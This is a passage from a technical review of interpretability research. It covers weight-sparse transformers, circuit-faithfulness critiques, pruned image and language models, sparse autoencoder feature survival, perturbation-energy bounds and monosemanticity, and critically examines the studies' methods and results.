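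By another measure, sparse weights may even make a model harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values, so that it could only be on or off, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Someone explaining such a node needs to say only when it is on, not how strongly. Among models of the same size, this change disrupted circuits less when the model had more nonzero weights. The results are noisy, but they suggest that a model with few nonzero weights puts more information into the strength of each activation.

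### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody will train a leading model this way, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and feed-forward block. The training penalised inaccurate translations. It also penalised any difference from the dense model's predictions when the two models were mixed, for example by running the first few layers of the dense model followed by the remaining layers of the sparse one.

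The researchers used text with a double quotation mark to test a four-layer dense model. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to the value it takes for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate that change back into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, choosing between a colon and a new line.

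This shows that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls the choice of quotation mark, but not that the dense model makes the choice by the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training such sparse models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to limit the compute needed.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

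Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories, measuring circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

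But a circuit that looks interpretable may not show how the full model works. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" depending on a name. Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and still found a circuit that gave those answers with over 95% accuracy. The circuit had about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10, so the nonsense was harder, but there is no reason for the full model to give such answers. Choosing nodes is itself a kind of training, because there are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of them will do things that the whole model never does.

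Drori also tested sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The circuit searches used only pairs of one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model can't simply be using this second rule, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits did use the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs.

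Normalisation is part of the problem. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and before the final prediction. A circuit with few nodes writes little into the stream, so rescaling amplifies what is left and can make a weak signal look decisive. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to pairs of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

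Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, but does not conclude the same of sparse training. The circuits Drori criticises also differ slightly from those of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, though Drori concedes that averages might have been more faithful. A reader of the post proposed removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because removing all of them at once allows large errors to cancel.

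These problems affect dense models too, so they don't necessarily undermine the comparison between sparse and dense models. But they could bias it if one kind of model benefits more from amplification. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found such a bias in image transformers, where unlimited amplification made the circuits of heavily pruned models look smaller than they were. Nobody seems to have checked how much of the 16-fold difference would remain with fixed scales.

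*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights without searching for circuits. It uses a language model to write a short account of when a given weight matters, then tests that account on new text from the whole training distribution. In two sparse transformers, 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. This is good independent evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret. However, at least 65% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test, so these models are still far from fully understood.

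Sparse training may not be the only way to get small circuits, since Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in an ordinary Llama model.

### Pruned image models

Pruning a finished model takes far less compute than training a sparse one, so it would be useful if it had the same benefits. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this early on with ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and trained the network further. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights. The number of neurons stays the same, so the pruned network could in principle have as many interpretable neurons as the original.

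"Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks" used network dissection to count a network's interpretable units as its weights were removed. This method compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with the parts that people have labelled with a concept, such as "dog" or "wheel". The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until the network had lost so many weights that its accuracy fell, so the result isn't evidence that pruning makes a network easier to interpret.

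Zhang compared dense and pruned image transformers at several levels, not only in single neurons. Wanda or magnitude pruning removed 70% or 90% of the pruned models' weights. Pruned models usually need further training to recover their accuracy, and this training might change how interpretable they are, so Zhang included a dense model with the same extra training.

Pruning made the weights divide more cleanly into groups. Zhang grouped the neurons of each feed-forward block so that connections were strong within groups and weak between them, then compared the result with randomly shuffled weights. The advantage over shuffled weights rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%.

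The circuits did not become simpler, though. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class. This limits the amplification described above and ensures that the compared circuits reproduce their models equally well. In the dense model, a circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the models pruned with Wanda, that share was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher. Their circuits had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, roughly what one would expect from removing that many weights from the whole model.

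Zhang also tested whether the model relies on these circuits. Restoring the pruned weights inside a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. The result on circuit size is a little less secure, because when Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their activations on other images instead of their averages, one of the 90% sparse models no longer had clearly larger circuits than the dense model. But no variation made the pruned models' circuits clearly smaller.

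The extra training, which served as a control, changed the measures for single neurons, SAE items and maps of important pixels about as much as pruning did. Researchers who compare a pruned and retrained model only with the original could easily mistake the effects of retraining for those of pruning.

The studies by Zhang and by Gao and colleagues differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why only Gao's found simpler circuits. Zhang's models kept 10% to 30% of their weights, and Gao's sparsest kept only 0.1%. Zhang's models also had to recognise a class of objects, which is much harder than choosing a quotation mark, as Gao's did. The timing of the sparsity may matter too, because a model that is sparse for most of its training can arrange its features to suit its few connections. However, Zhang cites a method that rewrites a finished model's weights as products of sparse matrices and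 finds smaller circuits, so training from scratch may not be necessary.

### Do features survive pruning?

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) asked which features of a language model survive pruning. They trained one SAE on the original model's activations and another on the pruned model's. A feature counts as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE are each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

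Their most striking result is that rarely active items survive much better than frequently active ones. The table gives the share of items that survived, along with perplexity on WikiText-2. Before pruning, perplexity was 64.2 for Gemma 3 1B and 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% | 333 |
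| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% | 34,020 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 2,583 |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share their weights with many other features, so they degrade more when pruning removes weights. They describe pruning as a kind of feature selection that keeps specialised information.

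The perplexities are a reason for caution. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently did better than magnitude pruning, but in their table for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning has the lower perplexity at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity (94, 333 and 4,472, compared with 286, 822 and 9,315 for Wanda). Yet more features survived with Wanda. Either something went wrong in the Gemma experiments, or feature survival is a poor measure of how well a model works. The Llama results look more normal and show the same pattern for rare items.

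A more serious problem is how the dictionaries are initialized. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the dictionary items matched (2.7% for the unpruned Gemma 3). But 73% matched between the unpruned Gemma 3 and a version with 20% of its weights removed. Since a pruned model can hardly be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, the higher match probably reflects how the SAEs were initialized.

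This is probably because the two dictionaries in each comparison started from the same random numbers. Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, which implies a shared start, though they don't say so directly. They take the gap between 3% and 73% as proof that their results reflect pruning and not the randomness of SAE training. But if the start was shared, the gap shows nearly the opposite, because most of the agreement would come from the starting point.

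A shared starting point could also explain why rare items survive so often. An item changes mainly when it is active, so a rare item may end training close to where it began. Suppose training moves a rare item by 0.3 times its original length and a frequent one by its full length, in unrelated directions for the two models. The two copies of the rare item then have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+0.3^2) = 0.92$, which counts as surviving. The copies of the frequent item have a similarity of $1/(1+1^2) = 0.5$, which counts as destroyed. Neither similarity depends on whether the pruned model still uses the feature.

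The claim that pruning preserves rare features is unproven. Borobia and colleagues could easily test it, because they trained at least three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for each model. They could match the original model's seed 0 SAE with the pruned model's seed 1 SAE, separately for rare and frequent features.

They also tested whether surviving items have more effect on the model's predictions. They removed one item at a time from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into the model, and measured how much the predictions changed. In Gemma 3, the change was 0.695 for the 100 items that survived best and 0.696 for the 100 that survived worst. The two groups were just as close in the other models. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

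This null result is also weak. The SAE for Gemma 3 misses 37% of the variance in the activations, so putting its reconstruction into the model changes the predictions even if no item is removed. With 64 of 9,216 items active on a typical token, removing one should usually change little. The two averages are probably close because both consist almost entirely of reconstruction error. Subtracting the change caused by the full reconstruction would show whether the items differ.

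### Perturbation energy

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) examines when an SAE trained on the original model still works after pruning. Keeping the SAE's dictionary fixed avoids the problem of random seeds.

Suppose pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$. For an input $x_{\text{in}}$, the output moves from $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta = \Delta W x_{\text{in}}$. Let $f(x)$ be the SAE's reconstruction, and suppose that moving the SAE's input by some distance moves its output by at most $L$ times that distance. Then

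$$\lVert x' - f(x')\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x - f(x)\rVert + (1+L)\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The activation that the SAE should reconstruct has moved by $\lVert\delta\rVert$, and the reconstruction has moved by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. In the worst case the two movements add up. For a given SAE, the bound thus depends only on the size of $\delta$. Its average square is the perturbation energy:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[x_{\text{in}}x_{\text{in}}^\top\big]$$

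Apart from a constant, $\Sigma$ is the matrix $H$ that SparseGPT uses. Magnitude pruning ignores $\Sigma$ and treats all channels as equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and SparseGPT uses the whole matrix.

The off-diagonal entries can matter a lot. Suppose two channels each have an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.9. If a neuron has weights 1 and −1 on them, deleting both weights produces a mean squared error of only $1 + 1 - 2\cdot 0.9 = 0.2$ in its output, because the two contributions mostly cancel. If both weights are 1, the error is 3.8. The estimate from Wanda's score is 2 in both cases.

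The theory therefore predicts that SAEs should suffer most from magnitude pruning and least from SparseGPT. Gupte and colleagues tested this with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Two of them involve removing dictionary items. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether removing the items for an irrelevant property, such as gender, stops a classifier from using it to guess someone's profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the items for one class harms the recognition of that class and no other. Higher is better for both. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed, averaged over all layers:

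| Method | Perturbation energy | Variance explained | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 88.1% | 0.284 | 0.0450 |
| Magnitude | 52.7 | 79.3% | 0.182 | 0.0131 |
| Wanda | 26.5 | 86.3% | 0.250 | 0.0330 |
| SparseGPT | 24.1 | 84.7% | 0.230 | 0.0325 |

Magnitude pruning clearly does the most damage, as predicted. Reconstruction alone is a poor test because the SAE still explains nine tenths as much variance as before, even though its TPP score has fallen by 71%. Someone who used the SAE's features to control the model would often change the wrong thing.

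The prediction that SparseGPT would do less damage than Wanda fails on this model. SparseGPT has the lower perturbation energy in every group of layers, yet Wanda scores better on eight of the nine SAEBench measures that Gupte and colleagues report. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which only sets an upper limit on the damage, but the claim that perturbation energy governs the damage is too strong. SparseGPT did do better on most measures in the much smaller Pythia 70M.

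Gupte and colleagues also found that pruning damages the middle layers most, even though these layers have the lowest perturbation energy. They attribute this to damage from earlier layers accumulating in the residual stream, which the energy measure misses because it is computed one layer at a time. The pattern is fairly clear for Wanda and SparseGPT. With magnitude pruning, the last third of the layers did at least as badly as the middle third on some measures, losing 13% of the explained variance versus 11%, and 83% of the TPP score versus 79%.

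Gupte and colleagues then removed fewer weights from the early layers, starting at 20% and rising to 60% by the middle of the network, averaging 50% overall. Switching from a uniform 50% to this schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 for Wanda and from 141 to 98 for SparseGPT. The schedule spares the layers that feed into the middle layers, but not the middle layers themselves. They report no SAEBench scores for it, so it is unknown whether the SAEs benefit.

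### An old dictionary says little about readability

If an SAE trained on the original model still works after pruning, the pruned model is about as readable as before, because the natural standard for a fixed dictionary is its score on the original model. This doesn't show that pruning made the model easier to interpret. If pruning did give the model simpler features, the old dictionary might even fit worse, because it would still contain the old ones. The result is still useful because training SAEs for a large model is expensive, and a company that prunes its model before release would like to keep the ones it has.

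A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also fit a model that no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE for Gemma 3 to a copy of the model after Wanda, a pruning method, had removed half its weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the original model, and they recommend reusing SAEs on this basis. But the pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020 and can barely predict text. The fit may look better than it is, because a few channels with very large values can account for most of the variance.

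Training a new SAE on the pruned model doesn't settle the question either. For Gemma 3, SAEs trained on the original model missed 37% of the variance, while those trained on the model pruned to 60% sparsity with Wanda missed only 24%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning made the activations simpler. It probably did, but the pruned model's perplexity is above 110,000. A layer with nothing to interpret, because it gave the same output for every token, would be the easiest to reconstruct.

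Testing whether sparse weights make a model easier to interpret requires a measure of interpretability that can improve while the model still works. Two such measures are circuit size and the share of weights that someone can explain.

### Does monosemanticity cost accuracy?

Sparse training has drawbacks, but researchers disagree about whether readable neurons are themselves bad for a model. In *Learning from Emergence* (2023), Wang, Di and colleagues propose suppressing monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, during training. They suspect that large models work well partly because a smaller share of their neurons is monosemantic. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), Yan and colleagues reply that this pattern does not hold across different models. They advocate encouraging monosemanticity, which was associated with better performance when they trained language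 models on human preferences.

Both findings could hold for the models studied. A correlation between monosemanticity and performance doesn't show which causes the other, and a method that suppresses or encourages certain neurons also changes other things about training.

The theory of superposition also gives no single answer. Giving each feature its own neuron reduces accuracy when neurons are scarce, but may not when features share neurons only by accident, as the toy networks with negative initial biases suggest.

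Gao and colleagues found that their wider models were both more readable and more accurate, which fits this picture, although circuit size isn't the same as monosemanticity. They also found that training on more text made their sparse models predict better but generally made the circuits larger, a conflict unrelated to the number of weights.
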